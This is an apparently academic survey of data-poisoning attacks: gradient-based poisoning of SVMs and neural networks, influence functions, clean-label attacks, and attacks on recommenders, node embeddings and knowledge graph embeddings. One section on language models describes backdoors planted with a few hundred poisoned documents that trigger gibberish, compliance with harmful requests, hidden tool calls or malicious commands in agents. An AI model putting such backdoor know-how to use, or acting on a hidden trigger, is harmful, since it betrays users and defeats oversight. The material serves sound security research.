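K is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples. The simplest kernel is the dot product, which gives a straight boundary. Training sets the offset b and gives each training example a weight αⱼ between 0 and a maximum C. Examples on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin get weight 0 and have no effect on the boundary. Those on the margin, where yf(x) = 1, get intermediate weights, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary get the maximum.

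The attacker adds one example x_c with a chosen label and tries to maximise the hinge loss on the validation set:

A(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

A validation example contributes nothing if it is on the correct side of the boundary by at least the margin. Otherwise, its contribution grows steadily as it moves towards the wrong side. The attacker ultimately cares about the number of errors, but that number usually stays the same when x_c moves slightly, so it has no useful gradient.

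Next comes implicit differentiation. When x_c moves slightly, every example on the margin must stay on it, so the weights and the offset have to change by just enough to cancel the direct effect of the move:

Q_ss Δα + y_s Δb = −α_c ΔQ_sc

y_sᵀ Δα = 0

Each entry of Q is the kernel value for a pair of examples, multiplied by both their labels. The subscript s marks the examples on the margin, and c marks the attack point. The second equation preserves the balance between the two classes that SVM training enforces. The two equations form a linear system with one unknown for each margin example and one for the offset. Its solution gives the change in f at each validation example, and from that the gradient of A.

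The position of x_c enters the gradient only through the kernel, so the same derivation works for any differentiable kernel. Earlier attacks on nonlinear models produced a point in the abstract space where the kernel compares examples, which the attacker had no practical way to turn into a real input. Biggio and colleagues improved on this by moving the input itself, for instance the pixels of an image.

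The full procedure is short:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label.
3. Add the copy to the training set and update the SVM, starting from the previous solution.
4. Compute the gradient and move the copy a small, fixed distance along it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss almost stops rising.

The moves must be small because the derivation assumes that no training example joins or leaves the margin. The starting point also matters because the gradient is proportional to the attack point's weight, α_c. If the SVM comes to classify the point correctly and outside the margin, α_c drops to zero and the search stops. With a straight boundary, the loss can keep rising as the point moves away from the rest of the data, so the attacker must limit that distance.

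### What the digit experiments showed

The main tests used three pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each SVM was linear and trained on 100 images, with another 500 for validation and about 2,000 more per digit for the final test. In the runs that the paper shows, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of the starting image raised it much less, so most of the damage came from the gradient ascent.

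The attack images look like blends of the two digits. The lower part of a 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and a 4 gains a rounded blur shaped like the outline of a 0.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. One image in a training set of 100 is about 1% of the data, equivalent to 600 images in MNIST's full training set of 60,000. The runs were also chosen as examples. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many random samples, the error rose steadily with the poisoned share, though it varied a lot between samples. They optimised the points one at a time, so optimising them jointly might have raised the error further.

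The assumption that the attacker controls labels is a bigger limitation. A spammer can send any email, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. With emails, unlike digits, the attacker must also find a real message whose features match those the optimisation produces. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave them open.

### Differentiating through the training steps

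For a general model, implicit differentiation gives the gradient

dA/dx_c = −(∇ₓ∇_θ J) (∇²_θ J)⁻¹ ∇_θ A

The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. In the least-squares example at x = 1, the three factors are 7/3, 1/6 and −6, and the formula again gives 2.33.

With one parameter the Hessian is a single number, but with p parameters it has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A network with 450,000 parameters, small even in 2017, has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. Some methods can multiply by the inverse without writing out the full matrix. But the formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and people normally stop training a neural network well before that.

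Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore replace the inner problem with the steps that training actually takes. Gradient descent updates the parameters T times by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ J(θₜ)

where η is the step size. Each update is an ordinary formula, so the attacker can differentiate through all T of them, a technique known as unrolling. In the least-squares example with x = 1, a starting slope of 0 and η = 0.1, three updates give an estimate of −0.30 for dw/dx and five give −0.37. The exact value is −0.389, so a short, unfinished training run can be good enough to guide the attack.

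Plain unrolling stores the parameters from every training step, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this by running training in reverse from the final parameters, undoing one update at a time and accumulating the gradient as they go. This works only if the updates are smooth and reversible, as they are for gradient descent with a fixed step size.

The tests of the method used spam and malware detectors, each trained on 100 examples. On the spam data, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training set could raise the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. Poisoned examples made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other and somewhat less well on the neural network. Those made for the neural network did much less harm to the linear classifiers.

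On ten-digit MNIST with 1,000 training images, 60 poisoned images nearly doubled a linear classifier's error rate. In a separate attack meant to make the classifier label 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and had little effect on most other digits.

The method was developed to attack deep learning, but its result there was weak. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 had no significant effect on a convolutional network, while the same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Because the search is local and the test was small, the network may have been robust, or the search may have failed to find a good attack.

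### Influence functions

Another way around retraining is to ask how much each existing training example matters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s for this purpose. They imagine increasing the weight of one training example z by a tiny amount ε. At the old optimum the gradient of the average loss was zero. The extra weight adds ε∇ℓ(z), and the parameters must shift by some Δ to cancel it:

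H Δ + ε ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The effect on the loss at a test example follows by the chain rule:

I(z, z_test) = −∇ℓ(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

From right to left, the factors measure how strongly z affects the parameters, how much the other training data limits that effect, and how much the resulting parameter change affects the loss on the test example. Removing z from a training set of n examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. The attacker can compute H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_test) once and then score each training example with one dot product, which is why later researchers adapted the formula to rank the triples in a knowledge graph.

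The estimate is good when z is a small part of the data. A least-squares model trained on (1, 1), (2, 2) and the poisoned point (2, −1) has a slope of 0.333. The formula predicts that removing the poisoned point will raise the slope by 0.37, but the true rise is 0.667, because H still includes the poisoned point's curvature. With a hundred copies of each clean point, the predicted rise is 0.0118 and the true rise is 0.0119.

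Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining on MNIST. The two matched closely for a linear classifier. For a small convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86. For an SVM, the formula greatly overestimated the effects, because the hinge loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. Using a slightly rounded version of the loss fixed this and gave a correlation of 0.95.

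These tests removed one example at a time, but an attacker with a larger budget removes many. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the approximation can be inaccurate when a group of examples is removed together. They add a second-order term, which improved the estimates for linear models.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

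Influence functions can also guide changes to a training example z, because differentiating I with respect to its features shows which small changes would most increase the loss on a chosen test example. Koh and Liang observe that for continuous data this is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack, but they constrain it much more tightly, keeping the labels correct and the change to each image too small to see. This clean-label attack doesn't require the attacker to control the labels.

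They tested the attack on a classifier that tells dogs from fish, trained on 900 images of each. The model initially classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, they tried to flip the prediction by altering training images. One altered image was enough for 57% of the targets, two for 77%, and ten for all but one.

Koh and Liang's task was easier than the failed attack on the convolutional network in at least two ways. They wanted one wrong prediction at a time, not a higher error rate overall. They also retrained only the network's last layer, so the altered images could not change the features that the rest of the network extracts. Ambiguous images, such as a photograph containing both a dog and a fish, were the most useful to alter. The changes were invisible in the pixels but large in the network's features, where a defender might detect them.

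Gradient matching extends clean-label attacks to models that train from scratch. The attacker computes the gradient that would teach a surrogate model the desired error, g_target, and the gradient that the poisoned examples produce in ordinary training, g_poison. Small changes to the poisoned examples then bring the two into line by minimising

1 − (g_poison · g_target) / (‖g_poison‖ ‖g_target‖)

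This is zero when both gradients point the same way. A training step on the poisoned examples, whose labels are all correct, then also moves the model towards the error. The attacker no longer has to solve the inner problem for every candidate, but the attack is less reliable because gradients that align at one stage of training may diverge later.

Language models can also learn something that their training text never states. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) used gradient-based optimisation to teach models a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither appeared in the training data, so a filter that searches the data for the unwanted behaviour would find nothing. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) were poisoned, and benchmark scores did not fall.

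### Number or share in language models

Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as training sets grow, and they do in the least-squares example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that at least one kind of attack on large language models does not. This is worrying because most attackers could not write enough text if they had to poison a fixed percentage of the training set.

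They studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a specific trigger. Their poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smaller sizes, on half or double that amount. They measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the output is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

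The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with rises above 200, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the models did not all respond alike. In charts published by Anthropic, which helped run the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. The two largest models also began to respond after fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

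The result was similar for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In this case, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on it.

Clean data protects the least-squares model but not these. One likely reason is that clean and poisoned points in the least-squares example all affect the same slope, so the clean points offset the poison, whereas ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't counteract what the model learns from the poison.

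In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a more formal explanation, based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. They ask how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the model's features are fixed, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so a share one hundredth the size needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. This explains why dilution has little effect on the attack, but not why it would have none, since with a fixed number of poisoned examples the trigger would still have to get stronger as the clean data grew.

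The number 250 is specific to a simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. These results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

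In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which they poisoned only the initial training text and the backdoor, which made an agent run a malicious command, had to survive several further stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model), the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another.

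In between, the pattern is unclear. With the weaker trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at the 0.1% level differed widely, so the results neither confirm nor refute a constant threshold. They do show that 250 documents are not always enough. The behaviour was more complex than gibberish and also had to survive later training, which Souly and colleagues did not test for their pretraining backdoors. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

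Evidence on whether larger models retain poison better is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success at the 0.1% level increased with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for text that promotes one entity over another. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models ten to twenty times larger. The kind of poison may explain the difference, since ordinary fine-tuning can shift a general preference, but ordinary fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

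All these attackers want a particular behaviour. When an attacker only wants to make a model worse overall, the usual measure is still the share of poisoned text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under standard smoothness assumptions the damage grows with the square of the poisoned share when that share is small, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to about a hundredth. In their own language models, the damage instead followed a power law with a fractional exponent. They hypothesise that this happens because training stops before the parameters have settled in the directions where the loss is flattest.

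## What changes when the model learns relations

The bilevel problem is almost the same for KGE models as for classifiers. In Bhardwaj's version, the attacker chooses an edited training graph instead of a set of poisoned examples, and the parameters learned from it are mainly the rows of the entity and relation tables. If Karl wants to hide his link with Joe, his objective could be to maximise the negative of the score that the trained model gives to (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe).

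The methods for solving the problem carry over much less well.

| Part of the framework | Classifier | KGE model |
|---|---|---|
| Bilevel problem | Choose data, then train | The same |
| Typical edit | A small move of an input, or a flipped label | A whole fact added or deleted |
| Gradient with respect to the data | Available for most models | None through the look-up table |
| Connection between examples | Common parameters only | Triples also share entities |
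| Source of negative examples | Labels in the data | Corruptions made up during training |
| Success | A wrong label or a higher loss | A change of rank among competitors |
| Evasion | A standard threat | Hardly possible |
| Limit on visible changes | Often a maximum change per pixel | None that researchers agree on |

### Why the gradient disappears

The attack on support vector machines moved an image in small steps along a gradient, but a triple is either in the graph or not.

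The model reads each entity's vector from a look-up table, so if the attacker replaces Account42 with Account7, training reads a different row, and there is no row in between. The score therefore has no derivative with respect to the name, even if the attacker treats triples as partly present. The attacker can use the derivative with respect to Karl's vector to work out where that vector should move, but can edit only the triples.

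An attacker can't easily use trial and error instead. Some black-box attacks on image classifiers change a few pixels, query the model, and keep the changes that help. As Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind The Margins*, these attacks rely on continuous inputs. Poisoning also adds a delay, because an edit doesn't affect the model's answers until the victim retrains.

A partial solution is to multiply each triple's loss by a weight, which is 1 if the triple is in the graph and 0 if it is not, and to differentiate with respect to these weights instead. The total loss changes smoothly with the weights, so implicit differentiation becomes possible again. For a triple already in the graph, this gives the influence function of Koh and Liang. To cover additions as well, however, the attacker needs a weight for every triple that could exist.

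### Counting the possible edits

FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. An attacker who wants to add one triple with a given entity as its subject can combine any relation with any object:

14,541 × 237 = 3,446,217

This number roughly doubles if the entity can also be the object. For deletions, the attacker can choose only among the triples that already mention the entity. The training set has about 37 of these per entity on average, and at most a few thousand for the best-connected entities.

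If retraining took one minute, testing all 37 deletions would take 37 minutes, but testing all 3.4 million additions would take six and a half years. An attacker allowed two additions would have 5.9 trillion pairs to consider.

The graph could contain 14,541 × 237 × 14,541 triples, or about 50 billion. A table with one four-byte number for each would take 200 gigabytes, and only one cell in 184,000 would represent a training triple. Bhardwaj considers it impractical to compute gradients for such a table and instead estimates the effect of each candidate separately. This is feasible for deletions, but attacks that add triples also need a way to avoid examining most of the candidates.

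### Fake users in recommender systems

Models with a single relation fall between classifiers and KGE models, and several attacks on them can still use gradients. For example, a recommender system predicts how users will rate films. A common method gives each user i a vector uᵢ and each film j a vector vⱼ, and predicts the rating as their dot product. This is much like a KGE model whose only relation is "rates", except that each fact includes a numerical rating.

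Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, consider an attacker who registers fake users and chooses their ratings. Because a rating can rise by 0.1, the attacker can follow a gradient. One of the training methods they attack also makes the gradient cheap to compute. It fits the film vectors while holding the user vectors still, then does the reverse, so each vector is the solution of its own small least-squares problem. When fake user i changes the rating M̃ᵢⱼ, the film's vector moves at the rate

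∂vⱼ/∂M̃ᵢⱼ = (λI + Σ u uᵀ)⁻¹ ũᵢ

where ũᵢ is the fake user's vector, the sum covers everyone who rated film j, and λ is a constant that discourages long vectors. The matrix to invert has one row for each number in a vector, perhaps 100, whereas the Hessian of the full model could have millions. This saving has a cost in accuracy, because the formula treats the genuine users' vectors as fixed, although retraining would move them too.

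To check the formula, suppose each vector is a single number, and λ and every user's number are 1. If three genuine users and one fake user have rated a film, raising the fake rating by 1 moves the film's number by 1/5. With 99 genuine users and one fake user, it moves by only 1/101.

The gradient does not help the attacker decide which films a fake user should rate, because that choice is discrete. In their main attack, Li and colleagues picked the films at random and optimised the ratings. On MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings, this distorted the predictions more than random ratings did. But genuine users do not choose films at random, and a standard statistical test could tell the fake users from the genuine ones. A second version, which kept the fake ratings close to each film's usual ratings, did slightly less damage and passed the test, though other tests might still detect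 it.

### Networks with one kind of link

Social and citation networks contain only links that are present or absent, with no ratings. Node embedding methods learn a vector for each node. DeepWalk, one of the best known, takes many short random walks through the network and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk. A random draw has no derivative, so this method might seem even harder to differentiate than a look-up table.

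A result by Qiu and colleagues gets round the problem. They showed that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix Z, which measures how much more often two nodes appear together than chance would predict. Z follows by ordinary arithmetic from the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. This gives the attacker a differentiable path:

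links A → matrix Z → vectors X → damage

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, follow this path backwards. They let each entry of A take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust the entries by gradient steps. To add links, they choose the absent links whose entries end up closest to 1. Absent links start at 0.001, because an entry of exactly zero would receive no gradient.

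The attack was tested on link prediction in Cora, a citation network, using DeepWalk and a similar method called LINE. The table gives average precision, which measures how well the scores separate real links from false ones. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5 because half the links in the test set are real.

| Method and edit | No attack | 300 random edits | 300 optimised edits |
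|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, additions | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 |
| LINE, additions | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 |
| DeepWalk, deletions | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| LINE, deletions | 0.909 | 0.886 | 0.861 |

The optimised additions reduced DeepWalk to guessing, while random additions had no noticeable effect.

However, an attacker doesn't always need the gradient. When the aim was to make two chosen nodes look similar, the optimised attack mostly linked each node to the other's neighbours. A simple rule did about as well by linking each of the two to nodes that rank as important for the pair under personalised PageRank, a standard measure based on random walks. Simple rules matter more for KGE models, where the attacker has no such gradient.

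### Predicting the effect of a link from eigenvalues

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, also treat DeepWalk as matrix factorisation, but they estimate the effect of a whole link directly. The best vectors of a given dimension capture the strongest patterns in the matrix, and DeepWalk's loss measures what they leave out. Eigenvalues describe the strength of these patterns, so an attacker who can predict how a link will change the eigenvalues can estimate the new loss without retraining.

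The eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u here satisfy Au = λDu, where D contains the number of links of each node. Adding or removing a link between nodes i and j changes an eigenvalue by approximately

Δλ = Δw (2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²))

Δw is +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal, and the eigenvector is scaled so that uᵀDu = 1.

In a network of four nodes linked in a square, one eigenvalue is −1, and the entries of its eigenvector alternate between 0.354 and −0.354. Adding a diagonal joins two nodes with equal entries, so the formula gives Δλ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and predicts a new eigenvalue of −0.5. The true value is −0.667. The error is large because one more link is a big change to a network of four nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann found the error to be negligible on the larger Cora network.

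They then compared the estimated and actual loss for 20,000 possible changes to Cora. The correlation was 0.90 for the formula but 0.11 for a gradient-based estimate. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so even where one exists, it can be a poor guide to discrete edits such as adding a whole link.

On a network of political blogs, adding 6% more links cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. In a targeted attack on Cora, the attacker could make a generous number of link changes, up to three more than the number of links the target node had. The attack made the classifier mislabel 78% of the targets on average, compared with 34% for random changes.

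Deleting 6.3% of Cora's links to attack DeepWalk also did modest harm to other methods, with classification scores falling by 2% to 9% across the six methods tested. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Bojchevski and Günnemann found that deletions harmed link prediction on Cora more than additions did. These conflicting results suggest that neither kind of edit is always stronger.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, study a model with an explicit formula for the probability of each link. They differentiate these probabilities with respect to a single link, and also try retraining only the vectors of the two nodes it connects. They report that both methods approximate full retraining well. Partial retraining doesn't require a differentiable graph, so it could also work with a look-up table, but it ignores any effect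 on other vectors.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network computes a node's output from the features of its neighbours, so the adjacency matrix is part of the calculation. In a very simple network, the output of node u might be

hᵤ = Σᵥ aᵤᵥ xᵥ

where xᵥ holds the features of node v, and aᵤᵥ is 1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 if not. The derivative with respect to aᵤᵥ is xᵥ, even when the link is absent. The attacker can therefore estimate the effect of a link that does not exist yet, which a look-up table does not allow.

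Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, combine this with unrolling, the method of differentiating through the steps of training. Their victim classifies nodes, for instance by assigning topics to papers in a citation network. The attacker trains a simplified surrogate and computes gᵤᵥ, the rate at which the damage after training grows with aᵤᵥ. Each possible change then gets the score

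S(u, v) = gᵤᵥ (1 − 2aᵤᵥ)

The score is gᵤᵥ for an absent link and −gᵤᵥ for an existing one, because an existing link can only be removed. The attacker makes the change with the highest score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the budget runs out. Every step adds or removes a whole link, so the result is always a valid network.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that changing 5% of the links in Citeseer, another citation network, raised the share of misclassified nodes to over 30%. Zügner and Günnemann found that a poisoned model could do worse than a simple baseline that ignores the links, even though the attacker knew nothing about the model. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same kind of gradient to link prediction.

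### Why these methods fail with many relations

In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) observe that the attacks on node embeddings work only for methods equivalent to matrix factorisation, and that knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models are too varied for these attacks to apply.

A knowledge graph has a separate adjacency matrix for each relation, all over the same entities. Merging the matrices would turn (Joe, owns, Account42) and (Joe, deposits_into, Account42) into the same link. Keeping them separate produces a three-way table, and there is no equally simple way to calculate the best vectors for it. DistMult and ComplEx can be seen as factorising this table, but their vectors have to be learned by gradient descent. ConvE adds a neural network, and TransE uses distances instead of products.

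The approach for graph neural networks fails on KGE models because they don't multiply anything by an adjacency matrix. Even if they did, the number of possible additions would be an obstacle. Bojchevski and Günnemann's version of Cora has 2,810 papers and about 3.9 million possible links, and they scored a random sample of only 20,000 when choosing links to add. FB15k-237 has nearly as many possible additions around a single entity.

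### How one edit spreads

In an ordinary classifier, training emails affect each other only through weights shared by all emails. Triples are more closely connected because they also share entity vectors. Every triple that mentions Account42 uses the same vector for it, and other triples help shape the vectors in the target triple. An edit therefore most strongly affects the entities it names and affects others through them.

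A one-dimensional version of TransE shows the effect. Every relation is a step of length 0, which draws linked entities to the same position, and the loss is the squared distance between them. Karl is linked to Account42, and each of them is also linked to an entity fixed at 0, so both start at 0. The attacker then links Account42 to an entity fixed at 1. After retraining, Account42 is at 0.4 and Karl is at 0.2, although none of the facts about Karl have changed.

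Sun and colleagues observed this kind of spread in a network of co-authors. They reduced the similarity of two chosen researchers from 0.67 to 0.37 by deleting only links that involved neither of them.

Zhang and colleagues propose indirect attacks on KGE models that use the same effect to avoid detection. Someone who doubts a prediction about Karl and Joe would probably check the facts that mention either of them, about 75 for two average entities in FB15k-237. Checking the facts about all their neighbours too could mean reading some 2,700, and each further step multiplies the number again. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the effect usually weakens with distance, as it does in the example.

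### Why entities move more easily than relations

To change the score of a target triple, an attacker can try to move the vector of either one of its entities or its relation. Zhang and colleagues choose entities because a relation usually appears in many more facts than an entity does. In FB15k-237, an average relation appears in about 1,148 training triples and an average entity in about 37.

In TransE, with squared distance, no negatives and all other vectors held fixed, the best vector for a relation is the average of o − s over its triples. The best vector for an entity that appears only as a subject is the average of o − r. Adding one false triple to n existing ones moves the vector by 1/(n + 1) of the distance to the value that triple alone would give. That is 2.6% for the average entity and 0.09% for the average relation. In WN18RR, where an entity has about 4 training triples and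 a relation about 7,900, the figures are 20% and 0.013%.

Some relations appear in only a few triples, and their vectors would be much easier to move. Moving one would still affect every prediction that uses the relation, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants to change just one prediction.

### Deleted facts can become false ones

The effect of deleting a triple depends on how training generates negatives. Suppose Joe has paid into Account42 and Account9, and the attacker deletes the fact about Account42. ConvE's training method treats every missing answer to (Joe, deposits_into, ?) as false, so each later pass through the data lowers the deleted triple's score, just as if the attacker had flipped a label in a classifier's training set.

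If Account42 was the only account Joe had paid into, deleting that deposit removes the query from training, so the query no longer lowers the deleted fact's score. If Joe has one other deposit, the deleted fact still rarely comes up as a negative when training draws corruptions at random. In a graph the size of FB15k-237, with one corrupted object per triple in each of 100 passes, the chance that corrupting that other deposit ever produces the deleted fact is below 1%. The same deletion could therefore do more harm under one training method than under another.

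Added triples also produce negative examples. Once (Karl, owns, Account9) is in the graph, training may replace Karl with Bob and lower the score of (Bob, owns, Account9), whether or not that triple is true.

### Changing a rank

A rank, like a count of errors, has no useful gradient, so attackers often try to lower the target triple's score instead.

However, a lower score does not always mean a worse rank. Suppose that, for (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), the model gives Joe a score of 5.0 and Bob 4.8. If an edit lowers these to 3.0 and 2.7, Joe still ranks first. If another edit leaves Joe at 5.0 but raises Bob to 5.1, Joe drops to second. The attacker can therefore lower the true answer's rank by raising the score of a false answer, known as a decoy.

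Scores are also hard to compare between queries. Memariani and colleagues note that each relation can have its own distribution of scores, so a drop of two points might be large for "owns" and trivial for "affiliated_with". An attacker with several targets therefore cannot simply add up the drops in their scores.

### Why evasion hardly applies

A spammer can reword an email to try to evade a trained filter, but Bhardwaj concludes that such evasion attacks are not realistic for KGE models. A trained KGE model answers queries from its stored vectors and no longer uses the graph, so deleting a triple after training changes no scores. An attacker can do little with the query either, because it consists of names from a fixed list. A misspelled name, or an account opened after training, has no vector and therefore no score.

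This conclusion applies to models that rely on look-up tables. A graph neural network that reads a node's neighbours when it makes a prediction can still be vulnerable, and Zügner and Günnemann cite attacks on such networks both during and after training. The evasion in the ROAR attack instead misled the analyst into asking a different question. Edits made after training can also become poisoning if they are still in the graph when the victim retrains.

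### What counts as an unnoticeable edit

For images, researchers often limit how much each pixel may change, assuming that people will not notice small changes. Graphs have no such standard, and each study sets its own limits. Zügner and Günnemann cap the number of changed links, forbid leaving a node with no links, and allow only marginal changes to the degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on). Li and colleagues compare fake users with genuine ones, and their attacker can also choose to disturb other recommendations as little as possible.

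The number of neighbours at each end of a link and the link's centrality may not reveal much about whether it is harmful. Bojchevski and Günnemann could not use either to distinguish the 1,000 most harmful links that their attack selected in Cora from other links.

Facts in a knowledge graph also have meanings. Memariani and colleagues point out that replacing an entity or relation may change what the graph means, so even a single edit is not necessarily small. A limit on the number of links would not stop an attacker from adding (Account42, owns, Joe), although anyone who read that triple would know it was wrong. Bhardwaj focuses on how effective attacks are and leaves stealth aside, but mentions work by Banerjee and colleagues on reducing an attack's "exposure risk".

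## Testing whether an attack worked

Because an edit takes effect only at retraining, anyone who wants to measure an attack has to train the model at least twice. Bhardwaj sets out the usual procedure:

1. Train a clean model on the original graph.
2. Rank the test triples with it, and keep those that rank highly as targets.
3. Generate the attacker's additions or deletions for these targets.
4. Apply the edits and train a new model with the same settings.
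5. Compare the two models' ranks for the targets, usually by MRR and Hits@1.

The targets must rank well before the attack because an attacker who wants to push a fact down gains nothing if it is already in 5,000th place. In their 2021 study of relation patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues add false triples and target every test triple that ranks 10th or better. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) tests both deletions and additions on at most 100 triples per model, all of which rank first. The smaller sample saves time, since one method, the influence function, took 79 minutes to choose deletions for 100 targets, while the fastest took less than a tenth of a second.

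Using the same settings for the clean and poisoned runs rules out tuning as the cause of a change in rank. Both studies also avoid early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving and could end the two runs at different points. A real victim might retune the model whenever the graph changes, and this procedure doesn't show whether retuning would reduce the attack's effect.

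### What retraining adds and what it costs

Attackers use influence functions and similar estimates to choose their edits, so a test that used the same estimates instead of retraining the model would have the same errors. Retraining can also show that an attack has backfired. In the pattern study, one group of attacks on TransE improved the decoys' ranks on WN18RR as planned, but also raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53.

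Bhardwaj and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings by applying the edits for all targets to the graph at once. ComplEx had 3,930 targets on FB15k-237, so testing them one at a time would have taken that many retrainings per attack. Even with this shortcut, the main comparison required 124 trained models, covering four models, two graphs and up to 15 poisoned versions of each graph.

The shortcut also changes what the experiment measures. Most of the attacks add two false triples per target, so attacking 3,930 targets can add up to 7,860 false triples to the graph, or 2.9% of the training set. Edits meant for one target may help or harm the attack on another. The results therefore apply to an attacker who makes thousands of edits rather than two.

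### Random edits and random seeds

Almost any change to the training graph will move some ranks, so researchers compare each attack with an equal number of random edits. Random edits among triples that share an entity with the target show whether the attacker's choice of edits is better than chance. Random edits anywhere in the graph show how much ranks move just from retraining the model on slightly different data.

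The gap between the two controls measures how much the location of a deletion matters. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted one random triple near each of ComplEx's targets on WN18RR, MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.85. The same number of random deletions anywhere in the graph lowered it only to 0.96. On FB15k-237, MRR fell to 0.65 in both cases, so location made no visible difference.

Competing attacks also need to be tested under the same rules. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their attacks its own random baseline, but the attacks edited only triples around the target triple's subject. A rival attack, CRIAGE, edited only triples around the object. Bhardwaj extended both so that they could edit triples around either entity. Zhang and colleagues had not published their code or said what share of possible additions their attack samples, so Bhardwaj reimplemented it, tried two shares and reported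 the more damaging result.

Training also introduces randomness. A random seed fixes the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the choice of negatives and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training). Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained each of several models with five seeds. ComplEx's MRR on FB15k-237 hardly changed, at 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but individual predictions were much less stable. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs agreed on the top-ranked entity in about 60% of queries or fewer. Varying just one source of randomness, or just the type of graphics processor, had a similar effect.

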